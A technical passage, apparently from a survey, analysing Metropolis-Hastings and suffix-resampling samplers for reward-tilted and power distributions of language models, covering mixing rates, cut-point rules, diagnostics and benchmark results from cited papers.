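The spectral gap measures how quickly a chain approaches π. Suppose each response has a number, such as 1 if it begins with B and 0 otherwise. Once the chain has reached π, the number at one step is correlated with the number at the next. For a chain with detailed balance, the spectral gap is one minus the highest such correlation across all ways of assigning the numbers. In the long run, each step multiplies the distance from π by one minus the gap. With a gap of 0.1, ten steps reduce the distance by a factor of almost three.

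The effective sample size of a chain, like that of a weighted list, is the number of independent samples from π that would estimate an average as accurately as the chain's T states do. If states k steps apart have correlation λᵏ, the effective sample size is T · (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). It depends on the quantity being averaged, so the same run can have an effective sample size in the hundreds for the last word of a response and only one or two for the first.

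### How fast is the whole-response chain?

The convergence rate of the whole-response chain can be calculated exactly. Suppose the chain starts at the response with the largest ratio of π to p, and call that ratio C, the coverage coefficient. The base model proposes a response y with probability p(y|x), and the chain accepts it with probability π(y|x)/(C · p(y|x)), so the chain moves to y with probability π(y|x)/C. At each step, it therefore either draws a response exactly from π, with total probability 1/C, or stays where it is. The probability that it has made no such draw after n steps is (1 − 1/C)ⁿ. From any other response, the probability of moving to y is at least π(y|x)/C, so no other start gives a slower rate.

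The spectral gap is therefore 1/C, which equals the acceptance rate of rejection sampling with a perfect ceiling. *Exact Convergence Rate Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* (2020) proves that this rate is exact in general. According to *Convergence Rate of Multiple-try Metropolis Independent sampler* (2021), Liu had already found it in 1996 for finite sets of states. The finite case covers any language model with a length limit.

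If π(y|x)/p(y|x) has no upper bound, the chain has no spectral gap. *Poincaré inequalities for Markov chains* (2022) gives an example in which the distance shrinks only as a power of the number of steps. Bounded rewards rule this out, but C can still be enormous.

In the two-token example, C is 7.36 and the gap is 0.136. From the worst start, Bb, the chain takes 29 steps to come within 1% of π. The next table shows how many independent samples from π would estimate Bb's share of the tilted distribution as accurately as 1,000 draws or steps of each method.

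| Method | Worth of 1,000 draws or steps |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 202 |
| Rejection sampling, exact ceiling | 136 |
| Whole-response chain | 73 |
| Suffix resampling | 42 |

(The general formula for weighted lists, which ignores the quantity being estimated, gives 310 for importance weighting.) Both chains do worse than the methods for independent draws. A suffix step uses a quarter fewer tokens here than a whole response, but that does not make up the difference. The example is unfavorable to suffix resampling because two-token responses leave almost nothing to reuse, but it is small enough to show exactly where the loss comes from.

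### The early-token bottleneck

Suppose every response has N tokens, so the length ratio is always one, and the sampler chooses cut points uniformly. The token at position j can change only if the cut falls at or before j, which has probability j/N. Each cut therefore redraws the last token but has only a 1/N chance of redrawing the first.

When the cut falls at position 1, the sampler proposes a fresh response and applies the usual acceptance rule, which is one step of the whole-response chain. From any current response, the chance that the first token changes is therefore exactly 1/N of the chance in the whole-response chain. If a quantity that depends only on the first token has a one-step correlation of 1 − g in the whole-response chain, its correlation under suffix resampling is 1 − g/N. The spectral gap of suffix resampling therefore cannot exceed g/N.

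In the two-token example, once the chains have reached π, the whole-response chain moves from A to B in 4.7% of its steps and suffix resampling in 2.4%. Dividing the second figure by the product of the tilted probabilities of A and B, 0.613 · 0.387, gives an upper limit of about 0.0995 for the gap. The actual gap, computed from the eigenvalues of the table of step probabilities, is 0.080. Suffix resampling takes 50 steps, or 75 generated tokens on average, to come within 1% of π, while the whole-response chain takes 58 tokens.

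The disadvantage is much greater for long responses, because a suffix step still generates at least about half a response on average, while the first token's rate of change falls as 1/N. In a run of 1,000 steps on 500-token responses, the sampler cuts at the start twice on average, and in 14% of such runs it never does. The first word is often unimportant. If the model chooses a method at token 20, the sampler tries to revise that choice about 40 times in the same run, and a revision takes effect only if the sampler accepts it.

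### Rewards spread over the whole response

The acceptance rate can fall much faster than 1/N. Suppose the base model generates N independent fair binary tokens, and the reward is β times the number of 1s. In the tilted distribution, each token is independently 1 with probability 0.731.

Now consider a full redraw from a typical tilted response. The acceptance probability is min{1, t} with t = exp((r(new) − r(old))/β), and min{1, t} is never larger than the square root of t. The average of that square root is a product over tokens, and each token contributes the factor

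( (1 + e^½)/2 ) · ( 0.269 + 0.731 · e^(−½) ) ≈ 0.943

The average acceptance probability is thus at most about 0.943ᴺ. For 100 tokens this bound is 0.3%, and a normal approximation gives a value below 0.1%. When the sampler redraws only the last m tokens, the kept tokens contribute equally to both rewards, so the same argument limits the acceptance probability to about 0.943ᵐ. Summing these bounds over the cut points that reach a given token limits how often the chain refreshes it.

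| Position in a 100-token response | Accepted redraws per step, at most | Steps between redraws, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 34,000 |
| 25 | 0.16% | 620 |
| 50 | 0.86% | 117 |
| 75 | 3.8% | 26 |
| 100 | 17% | 6 |

This target is easy because its tokens do not interact, so a sampler that could adjust them one at a time would need only a few visits to each. Yet after several thousand steps, a suffix chain will usually still have a first token from early in the run. Full redraws are easier to accept early on because the current response is still ordinary, but the cut rarely falls at the start before the reward has risen.

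The freezing is more severe when rewards vary more widely relative to β. If the rewards of base-model responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s · β, the average acceptance probability of a full redraw is the chance that a normal variable lies more than s/√2 standard deviations from its mean. This is 48% for s = 1, 16% for s = 2, 3% for s = 3 and 0.04% for s = 5. The binary example has s = 5 at 100 tokens. When s is near 1, only the factor of 1/N remains.

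### When keeping the opening pays

The disadvantage disappears if only the last token affects the reward and its probabilities do not depend on the earlier tokens. The sampler redraws the last token wherever it cuts the response, so that token changes as often per step as in the whole-response chain, and the sampler generates about half as many tokens.

The advantage is much larger when later choices matter only after earlier ones have succeeded. Take a 20-line proof with one token per line. The base model gets each line right with probability 1/2, and the reward is 5β for every correct line before the first mistake. Independent draws produce a complete proof about once in a million attempts. Suffix resampling keeps the correct lines and retries from the mistake. Each step extends the correct part with a probability between 1/40 and 1/20, and an extension adds two lines on average. Because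 the tilt is strong, the chain rejects nearly all proposals that would lose correct lines. The chain finds its first complete proof after a little over 200 steps.

This depends on the reward not counting anything after a mistake. If a correct line earned 5β anywhere in the proof, the chain could reach a proof with a wrong first line followed by 19 correct ones. Correcting the first line would mean redrawing all 20, and the sampler would accept that in only about one step in a million. Suffix resampling therefore works well for text whose quality builds on its opening, provided the opening is good.

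### Published bounds and hard cases

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, prove a lower bound for uniform cuts. They represent the possible responses as a tree, in which most tokens follow automatically and a few are real decisions, such as whether to prove a theorem by induction or by contradiction. If the first decision comes at token b of N, only a fraction b/N of the cuts can reopen it. A chain that starts with a choice whose target probability is at most one half still has that choice after n steps with probability at least (1 − b/N)ⁿ, so its distance from the target is at least

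(1 − b/N)ⁿ − 1/2

For b = 10 and N = 1,000, bringing the distance down to 1% takes at least 67 steps. In general, the mixing time grows at least in proportion to N/b. The paper's target is a power distribution, but this step of the proof uses only the fact that later cuts preserve the first decision, so it also holds for reward tilts.

The bound does not account for rejections. Zhou and colleagues assume that the target and the proposals are both close to uniform over the tree, which keeps acceptance high at every cut point. The binary example violates that assumption, and its waiting time for the first token is exponential in N. Cutting at decisions instead of uniformly is one of several possible remedies, and they also prove that it removes the dependence on N in their model.

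Karan and Du warn that Metropolis–Hastings can take exponentially long to mix if the starting point or proposal is poorly chosen, and that long sequences make this worse. Their sampler builds the response block by block partly to avoid bad starts. The lower bound of Rohatgi and colleagues implies that no cut rule would help when rewards are scattered at random over the possible responses.

Other kinds of access to a model can avoid this slowdown. Given scores for unfinished text, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) has a running time that grows roughly as the cube of the number of generation steps. A model that fills in gaps can revise any position without changing the rest of the text. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) runs a chain that resamples single tokens with BERT, starting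 from passages of real text. At high sampling temperatures, the time for the text to drift away from the original grows only as n · log n for n tokens. The chain samples without a reward, and high temperatures make its moves easy, so the result is stronger evidence that the chain avoids the left-to-right bottleneck than that it is a practical alternative.

### Signs of slow mixing in experiments

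Successive responses in QAlign share everything before the cut. Faria and Smith acknowledge that this limits how fast the chain can explore, and therefore its effective sample size.

The QUEST experiments show the effect more directly, although their main target omits the base model's probabilities. Faria and colleagues found that the cut points of accepted candidates moved towards the end of the sentence as β fell, as in the binary example. They also found many repeats among the accepted translations and suggested two reasons. The model has few plausible continuations near the end of a sentence, so it tends to write the same words again. Also, only a few of the likely sentences may have a high reward, which can leave the chain stuck at one of them. They add that once the chain reaches a high-quality region, it accepts only minor changes, which slows mixing further.

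QUEST did worse than ordinary sampling on longer source texts, as judged by a separate quality metric. Uniform cuts are one possible cause, since a longer translation needs more steps. Faria and colleagues think a weak reward is a more likely cause, because the reward metric had not seen such long texts in training and the reward kept improving at every length. But the reward would also improve if a chain's opening stayed frozen and only its endings got better, so the improvement does not rule out slow mixing.

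Stronger evidence of stagnation comes from power sampling. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) ran chains of 400 steps and found that they explored less as the power increased. The acceptance step came to resemble a greedy search that keeps only likelier text. A power target is a reward tilt with r/β equal to (k − 1) · log p(y|x) for power k, so the comparison is fair. Talwar and colleagues note that the log-probabilities of competing blocks of text differ by tens of units. If a base-model candidate's log-probability is 10 units lower than the current response's, the acceptance probability is about 0.00005 for k = 2 and 10⁻¹³ for k = 4. The chain almost always rejects the candidate in both cases, so the intended strength of the tilt hardly affects its behaviour.

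Faria and Smith chose QAlign's β to avoid such extremes, tuning it on 128 training problems until the sampler accepted about half of its candidates. They say this rate ensures good mixing. That rate does make severe freezing less likely, because acceptance depends on the spread of rewards relative to β. But it is an average over all cut points, so a sampler can reach 50% by accepting nearly all candidates from late cuts and few from early ones.

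### What can a user check with text and rewards?

The acceptance rate is the easiest diagnostic to use, but it is one of the least informative. In the two-token example, after a start with A, the faulty sampler that never cuts at position 1 accepts 77% of its candidates, while the correct sampler accepts 61%.

A plot of the reward over time is more useful. Dorman and colleagues plot each state's score and the running average. A steady rise means that the chain is still far from π, but a level plot does not prove that the chain has converged to π. For example, the faulty sampler's rewards fluctuate around 0.73β from the beginning, with no trend, although the correct average is 1.55β.

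A user can also compute an effective sample size from the same record of rewards. *An Order of Magnitude Time Complexity Reduction* (2025), a paper on statistical models unrelated to text, computes it from the log-likelihood at each step and reports it per minute of computing time, so that samplers whose steps take different amounts of time can be compared. For suffix resampling, rewards alone can be misleading because they may change freely with the ending while the opening stays fixed. A user should repeat the calculation for features of the opening, such as the method a solution uses, and for the final answer.

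Running several chains from independent starts can reveal problems that a single chain does not. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to one when they agree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which fits a statistical model to choices made by language models, runs four chains and requires a value below 1.01 and an effective sample size of at least 100. Meeting these thresholds would be less reassuring here. In the two-token example, four starts from the base model all begin with A 66% of the time, and four faulty samplers would then agree on the wrong distribution. It takes 29 starts to have a 95% chance that at least one begins with B. Even then, disagreement between the chains would reveal the fault but not how much probability B should have.

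The BERT study tests whether a chain still depends on its starting text by comparing numerical representations of the starting and current texts to measure the distance between them. A suffix chain can score well on this test by rewriting only what follows the first sentence. Counting the accepted cuts that fall in the opening is a more direct test, and it uses information the sampler already has. If a run accepts only three cuts in the first 20 tokens, it includes at most four versions of that opening, however many states it records.

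Independent base-model responses allow a further check of whether the chain has reached π. If it has, the share of its states with reward r divided by the share of base-model responses with that reward is proportional to exp(r/β), so the log of this ratio plotted against r/β is a straight line with slope one. If the first 30 tokens in the 100-token binary example still followed the base model, the slope would be about 0.7 in the range where the two sets of rewards overlap. Strong tilts leave little overlap, but Dorman and colleagues run chains at several tilt strengths, so neighbouring chains can be compared in the same way. The log ratio for two neighbouring chains, plotted against r, should have a slope equal to the difference between their values of 1/β.

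None of these checks can detect high-reward responses that neither the chains nor the base-model draws have produced.

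## Can better cut points or proposals speed it up?

Suffix resampling rarely cuts near the start of a response, and when it does, it usually rejects the new text. Moving the cut points earlier helps only with the first problem. To deal with the rejections, researchers have tried other proposals, several candidates per step, and several chains at once. Some of these methods need only text, and others need token probabilities.

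### Uneven cut points

A sampler may choose cut points by almost any rule, as long as its acceptance probability includes the ratio c(i|y′)/c(i|y). Suppose the rule gives each position a weight and cuts there with probability equal to that weight divided by W(y), the total weight of the response. If the weight of a position depends only on the tokens before it, the cut has the same weight in the old and new responses, because they share those tokens. Only the totals remain:

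α = min{ 1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/β) · W(old)/W(new) }

The length ratio is the case in which every weight is one.

A simple rule that needs only text is to cut at position i with probability proportional to 1/i. For a 500-token response these weights sum to 6.79, so the sampler regenerates the whole response in 14.7% of steps, instead of 0.2% with uniform cuts. It cuts within the first 20 tokens in 53% of steps instead of 4%. However, an average step generates 427 tokens instead of about 250. The length correction is also milder, since a move from 120 tokens to 80 multiplies the acceptance ratio by 1.08 instead of 1.5.

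Early cuts do not make candidates easier to accept. In the 100-token binary example, where each 1 earns a reward of β, uniform cuts take at least 34,000 steps on average to replace the first token. Always cutting at the start lowers this bound to 340 steps while only doubling the tokens generated per step, but the sampler must still generate at least 340 complete responses on average for one accepted move.

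*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* compares three rules for choosing the cut point in text that must obey a formal grammar. The uniform rule chooses every position with equal probability, the restart rule always regenerates the whole text, and the priority rule favours positions with high perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. A decoder that blocks ungrammatical tokens generates all the candidates, so the acceptance step needs the model's probabilities to correct for the decoder.

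After ten steps, restarts, which reuse nothing, came closest to the target. They had reduced the measured KL divergence by a factor of 5.07 relative to the decoder alone, compared with 2.42 for priority cuts and 2.11 for uniform cuts. The ranking is more reliable than the factors, because the measure differs from the true divergence by an unknown constant. The comparison also counts steps rather than tokens, which favors restarts because a restart generates more tokens than an average suffix.

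The ranking was different when the same paper used 100 generated files per method as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding software many varied inputs. With files from priority cuts, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in the SQLite database engine, compared with 28.3% with files from the decoder alone. Priority cuts also beat restarts, though the three rules differed little. The paper suggests that priority cuts may produce more variants of the same output, which suits a fuzzer. All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

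### The power distribution

Most later work on cut points samples from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(y|x)ᵏ for a power k above 1 (the papers write α for k). Sampling from it requires only the base model's probabilities, not a reward model.

Sampling each token at a low temperature does not give the power distribution. Suppose a response begins with C 40% of the time, followed by a single possible ending, and with D 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings. For k = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each whole response, so the one response with C has weight 0.4² = 0.16 and the three with D have a total weight of 3 · 0.2² = 0.12. It therefore begins with C 57% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1/2 squares the first-token probabilities instead, giving weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so it begins with C only 31% of the time. Karan and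 Du use a similar example to argue that the power distribution has a built-in form of planning, since it favors a token with a few likely continuations over one with many unlikely ones.

The power distribution is a reward tilt whose reward is proportional to log p(y|x), which a user who sees only text cannot compute. The experiments are still informative about exploration, because the proposal keeps a prefix and regenerates the rest, as it does for other reward tilts. The power distribution is probably a hard case, because every token contributes to log p(y|x), as in the binary example, whereas some rewards depend mainly on a few steps or on the final answer.

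### Building the response in blocks

Karan and Du start their chain on a partial response and extend it in stages. With their usual settings, the sampler generates 192 tokens and runs ten steps of suffix resampling on them, using the power distribution for texts of that length as the target. It then adds another 192 tokens, runs ten steps on all 384, and continues this way up to 3,072 tokens. The proposals come from the base model at temperature 1/k, so the acceptance rule also has to correct for the change of temperature.

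Generating the response in blocks gives the sampler more chances to revise the opening while little text depends on it. Over the 16 stages, an average of about 3.5 cuts fall within the first 20 tokens, compared with about one if the same 160 steps were run on a finished response of 3,072 tokens. But in the early stages, the sampler evaluates an opening using only the text generated so far. A user with a reward would therefore need a score for unfinished text, which a reward model for complete responses does not reliably provide.

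To produce a response of the full 3,072 tokens, the method's ten steps per block generate about 40 times that many tokens, according to a formula in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *PreSTO* cites up to 8.8 times for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The formula gives 8.8 times for responses of about 680 tokens.

The next table shows the percentage of problems solved by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Guo and colleagues quote these figures from Karan and Du. HumanEval consists of programming problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The last row shows the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

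| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling comes close to the trained model and beats it on programming. However, lowering the temperature gives 68% to 77% of each of power sampling's gains over ordinary sampling, and it needs no Markov chain.

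*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested the method with k = 4, 16 blocks, ten steps per block and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The method beat ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points on MATH500, but showed no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition for school students. Greedy decoding, in the table below, always takes the most likely next token.

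| Problems solved (%) | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4% under power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The target itself may favour repetition, because once a model has begun to repeat a phrase, it gives each further repeat a high probability. If so, a chain that mixed faster would repeat itself even more. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from approximating it, and we cannot tell from accuracy alone which of the two went wrong here.

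The MATH500 results also show little sign of wider exploration. With eight attempts per problem, the smaller Qwen model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once under power sampling and 408 under ordinary sampling. It solved two problems only under power sampling and ten only under ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that power sampling's average is higher mostly because it succeeds more reliably on problems that ordinary sampling also solves.

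Zhou and colleagues report better results on AIME 2026, where the uniform-cut version beat low-temperature sampling for all five of their models. For example, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 9.5% of the problems instead of 6.4%. But AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, and even their improved sampler did not differ significantly from low-temperature sampling there for either of the two models they tested.

### Cutting where the model is uncertain

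Zhou and colleagues keep the block-by-block chain and change only the cut points. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when several tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible. After an important choice, entropy often stays high for several tokens, so they look for where it first rises. In their experiments, the probability of a cut is proportional to the fourth power of the rise in entropy from the previous position. They never cut where entropy falls or stays level.

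The entropy at a position depends only on the tokens before it, so the weight of the cut cancels and the acceptance rule needs only the ratio of the totals, W(old)/W(new). In their convergence argument, Zhou and colleagues also assume that every cut, including one that regenerates everything, has a positive probability. Adding a small constant to each weight would ensure this.

They checked the rule by cutting MATH500 solutions at five positions with large entropy rises and five with small ones, and generating 16 continuations from each. The ratio of distinct final answers to continuations was 63% after large rises and 47% after small ones. In a second check, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled whether each cut fell at a real choice, such as a proof method or an intermediate goal. It was not shown which sampler had made the cut. On MATH500, 19.6% of entropy-based cuts fell at such a choice, compared with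 5.6% of uniform cuts.

Their mixing theorem assumes a tree of responses in which every path has d decisions, all with the same rise in entropy, and no rises anywhere else. The sampler then cuts at each decision with probability 1/d. If it cuts at the first, it regenerates everything that can vary. The target and the proposals are both close to uniform by assumption, so this full redraw has a probability of at least e^(−2η) of acting as an exact draw from the target, where η measures the departure from uniformity. The distance from the target after n steps is therefore at most

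(1 − e^(−2η)/d)ⁿ

and the mixing time grows in proportion to d, however many tokens the response has. With five decisions and η = 0, about 21 steps bring the distance below 1%. Uniform cuts need at least 67 if the first decision is at token 10 of 1,000.

The proof uses only the steps that regenerate everything after the first decision. A sampler that always restarts would take such a step every time, so by the same argument its mixing time would not depend on d either. At η = 0, every restart is an exact draw. The theorem therefore explains why entropy-based cuts beat uniform ones, but not why a sampler should keep a prefix. Keeping a prefix helps when the sampler would reject most full redraws, and the assumptions exclude that case.

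Entropy-based cuts were more accurate than uniform cuts in five of six paired comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The largest gain was on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 72.1% to 78.3%. On HumanEval, the same model scored slightly lower with entropy-based cuts (58.7%) than with uniform cuts (60.3%).

Zhou and colleagues also compared their sampler with best-of-n at about the same number of generated tokens. Their sampler scored higher in all six settings when best-of-n used ordinary samples, and in five of the six when best-of-n used low-temperature samples. But best-of-n selected answers by average log-probability, which sometimes picked worse answers than a single draw. Best-of-n would be stronger for a user with a good reward.

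Guo and colleagues save more computation by skipping the chain steps for any block in which entropy never exceeds a threshold. In the other blocks, the sampler cuts shortly before high-entropy tokens, so the model can also reword the text leading up to them. A local version regenerates text only within the current block, and a global version may cut anywhere. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA. These figures are biased upward because they take the better of the two versions and the best of four thresholds for each benchmark. Over eight repeated runs, they found significant gains on MATH500 at the lower thresholds, while scores on HumanEval and GPQA were similar to those of their own version of Karan and Du's sampler.

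The speedup is clearer. The local version ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the baseline, and the global version ran between 1.1 and 9.5 times as fast. Part of the local version's speed comes from never revising decisions made in earlier blocks, which gives up the exploration that early cuts are meant to provide.

The sampler is also only approximate, because it leaves out the ratio of cut probabilities. The cut's weight does not cancel here, since it depends on entropy after the cut as well as before it. Guo and colleagues measured the omitted ratio for the local version with one candidate per step. Its logarithm averaged almost zero with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the ratio is typically about 1.35 or 1/1.35. In 1.4% of accepted steps, the sampler could not have chosen the same cut from the new response, so an exact sampler would have rejected the move.

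They call the overall effect negligible, based on a test that compares the average log-probability of responses. The test found no difference between the local version and Karan and Du's sampler, but it would miss any change that doesn't affect that average. When the weights depend only on the prefix, a chain that omits W(old)/W(new) samples from π(y|x) · W(y), so it overproduces responses in which the model is often uncertain.

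### Rewriting by prompt

Prompting a model to revise the whole text can change the first sentence and keep the second, which no cut rule can do. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) uses Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-following model, to paraphrase the current sentence at every step. In the paper's example, "How are you?" becomes "How art thou?". A sampler that edits one word at a time would have to pass through a sentence like "How art you?", which it would probably reject.

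For a reward-tilted target, the ratio inside the acceptance rule is

exp((r′ − r)/β) · [ p(y′|x) / p(y|x) ] · [ q(y|y′) / q(y′|y) ]

None of the probabilities in the acceptance ratio cancel, so the user needs the base model's probabilities for both texts, the probability of the forward edit, and the probability that the same prompt would turn the new text back into exactly the old one. Estimating that last probability by counting how often the original comes back would take far too many samples when the original is long.

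Symmetrical edits cancel q from the acceptance ratio, but the base model's probabilities still matter. In the two-token example, suppose an edit swaps the first letter and leaves the second alone. The swap is equally likely in both directions, but A is nine times as likely as B under the base model. If the sampler ignores that factor and its only other move redraws the second letter, the chain settles at 81% Bb instead of the correct 37%.

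Forristal and colleagues sample from an easier target, which combines a style score and a similarity score and does not include the base model's probability. They still need the edit probabilities, but they do not use the exact ones. Flan-T5-XXL often returned the sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain. To make the sampler accept changes more often, they replaced the probability of the reverse edit with the probability of copying the old sentence. They acknowledge that this is not enough for the usual convergence guarantee.

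In a test with a known target distribution over paraphrases of a 13-token sentence, the samples' average score was more accurate after ten rewriting steps than after 130 single-token steps. This is good evidence that large edits move through the possible texts faster, but weaker evidence that they reach the right distribution, because the test compares only one number per sample.

### Several candidates or several chains

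Multiple-try Metropolis generates several candidates from the same cut. Guo and colleagues use five and need log-probabilities to weigh them. For a reward tilt with uniform cuts, the model's probabilities cancel, and the weight of candidate j is

wⱼ = exp((rⱼ − r(old))/β) · |old|/|yⱼ|

The sampler picks one candidate with probability proportional to its weight and accepts it with probability

min{ 1, W / (W − wⱼ + 1) }

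where W is now the sum of the candidates' weights, and the 1 is the weight of the current response. If five candidates all score β below the current response and have the same length, the sampler moves with probability 74%, compared with 37% for one candidate. Five ordinary steps with the same candidates would produce at least one move 90% of the time. Multiple tries therefore save waiting time, since the candidates can run in parallel, but they do not save tokens. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests on MATH500, five candidates per step gave 75.4% and one gave 72.4%, but the five-candidate sampler generated more text.

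Prefetching reduces waiting time without changing the chain. An ordinary sampler must accept or reject one candidate before it can request the next. *PreSTO* uses the fact that the next request often does not depend on that decision. If the next cut is no later than the current one, the sampler will keep only tokens that the old response and the candidate share, so it can request both continuations at once. If the next cut is later, the sampler can still request the continuation it would need after a rejection, because a rejection leaves the response unchanged.

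Across 105 combinations of samplers, models and datasets, the median speedup was 1.71 times for Karan and Du's sampler, 1.91 for entropy-based cuts and 2.33 for multiple tries. A user who pays by the token would also pay for the continuations that the sampler discards.

PreSTO uses log-probabilities for its power target, but the argument about shared prefixes requires only text. The responses in each stage have the same length, so the sampler can draw the next cut before generating the candidate. If lengths vary, it can draw each cut from the range 1 to the maximum length and stay at the current response whenever the cut falls beyond its end. Every response long enough to contain a given cut then has the same probability of being cut there, so the acceptance rule no longer includes the length ratio.

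Running separate chains in parallel is simpler, but each chain needs its own burn-in and can get stuck with its first opening. Forristal and colleagues run ten chains per sentence and keep the best final result. This is a sensible way to search, but the result is no longer a sample from the target distribution.

Chains can also help one another. In tempering with swaps, also called replica exchange, each chain has a different tilt, and neighbouring chains sometimes exchange responses. For chains with constants β₁ and β₂ and current rewards r₁ and r₂, the acceptance probability for a swap is

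min{ 1, exp( (1/β₁ − 1/β₂) · (r₂ − r₁) ) }

Each response's base-model probability is the same before and after the swap, so it cancels and the rule works with text alone. The most weakly tilted chain can be the base model itself, which supplies fresh openings at every step. In the 100-token binary example, six chains with evenly spaced values of 1/β, from zero to the intended tilt, would accept about half of their swaps once converged, whereas a full redraw at the intended tilt succeeds about 0.065% of the time. The chains in between must still revise openings themselves, or the swaps will only pass the same few openings back and forth. *PreSTO* lists replica exchange among the existing alternatives for power sampling.

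Physicists using transition path sampling, the method that Dorman and colleagues use to find rare model outputs, can also keep the end of a trajectory and regenerate its beginning when the simulation can run backwards in time, as many can. A left-to-right language model cannot do this, because finding the right distribution of openings for a fixed ending requires a sum over all possible openings.

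### What remains without log-probabilities

The table shows which remedies leave a reward-tilted chain exact when the user sees only text. Every remedy that keeps part of a response also needs prefix continuation.

| Remedy | Exact with text alone? |
|---|---|
| Restarts | Yes, and complete responses are enough |
| More cuts near the start, or cuts at sentence boundaries | Yes, with the ratio of total weights |
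| Cuts at high entropy | Only with a substitute for entropy |
| Block-by-block sampling | Only with a score for unfinished text |
| Rewriting by prompt | No, except to produce the starting response |
| Multiple tries | Yes |
| Prefetching | Yes, if the sampler can draw cuts in advance |
| Tempering with swaps | Yes |

As a proxy for entropy, the user can send the same prefix several times and count the distinct continuations, much as Zhou and colleagues did to check their rule. Positions with more distinct continuations get a higher weight. The counts are noisy, but the chain remains exact if the sampler stores each count and reuses it whenever the same prefix recurs, because any fixed set of positive weights is a valid cut rule.

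The extra tokens are harder to justify. Suppose a 1,000-token response has 40 sentences, and the sampler measures variety at the start of each one with 16 continuations of ten tokens. With uniform cuts at sentence starts, an average step would generate about 500 tokens of new text and use another 3,200 to measure variety at its 20 or so new sentences. The ten-token continuations may also differ only in how they phrase the same idea, while continuations long enough to reach a final answer would need far more tokens. Even with exact entropies, Zhou and colleagues found that cuts at uncertain positions produced only about a third more distinct answers than cuts at the others. Most text-only users would probably get more from the same tokens by using a rule that cuts earlier, with occasional restarts.

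## What do scores for unfinished text add?

The samplers described so far score only complete responses, so they finish a response even when its first sentence has ruined it. With a scorer for unfinished text, a sampler can drop a poor opening early and use the computation on better ones. This can reduce the computation by a factor exponential in the length of the response, but only if the scores are accurate enough.

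### The exact value function

The ideal score for a prefix s is its value V(s), the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s. The exact tilted probability of each next token is proportional to the base model's probability for that token times the value of the resulting prefix. In the two-token example, the value is 2.728 before the first token, 1.859 after A and 10.543 after B.

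A user who sees only text can apply this rule by rejection sampling, one token at a time. The sampler draws a token a from the base model after the prefix s and accepts it with probability V(sa)/(c · V(s)). The constant c must be at least the largest factor by which one token can raise the value. Each step then takes c draws on average.

In the example, B raises the value by a factor of 3.86, and a following b raises it by a factor of 1.91. Their product is the coverage coefficient, 7.36. Complete-response rejection sampling needs draws in proportion to this product, whereas token-by-token sampling needs draws in proportion to each factor separately. With the smallest valid constant c at each prefix, token-by-token sampling uses 5.5 tokens on average instead of 14.7. For the strings of 100 random letters that must avoid the letter c, it needs about 150 letters instead of 4 · 10¹⁷ complete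 strings.

Process reward models, which rate partial solutions, are the most common scorers of this kind. If the target is the base model restricted to correct answers, the value of a prefix is the chance that the base model will finish it correctly. Several open process reward models for mathematics are presented as estimating this chance. For other tilts, predicting the average reward is not enough, because the average of exp(r/β) is higher than exp(average r/β) when rewards vary. In the example, the average r/β is 0.5 after A and 1.5 after B, and using exp(0.5) and exp(1.5) as values would give B a probability of only 23%. Changing the base model or β also requires new values.

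Even exact values give poor results if the sampler keeps only the prefixes that score highest, as beam search does. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with random bits. In a 20-bit version, a string that starts with 1 has reward 1/512. A string that starts with 0 has reward 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The value is 1/512 after a 1 and 1/1,024 after a 0, so a greedy search starts with 1 and gets a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to base probability times reward produces a string that starts with 0 a third of the time, and in those cases the reward is always 1.

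### How small errors multiply

Computing V exactly is generally as hard as computing Z, so developers usually approximate it with a network V̂. They draw responses from the base model, cut them at various points, and train V̂ by regression to predict exp(r/β) from the part before the cut. V̂ contains errors because the data are finite, the network may be unable to represent V, and training may not find the best fit.

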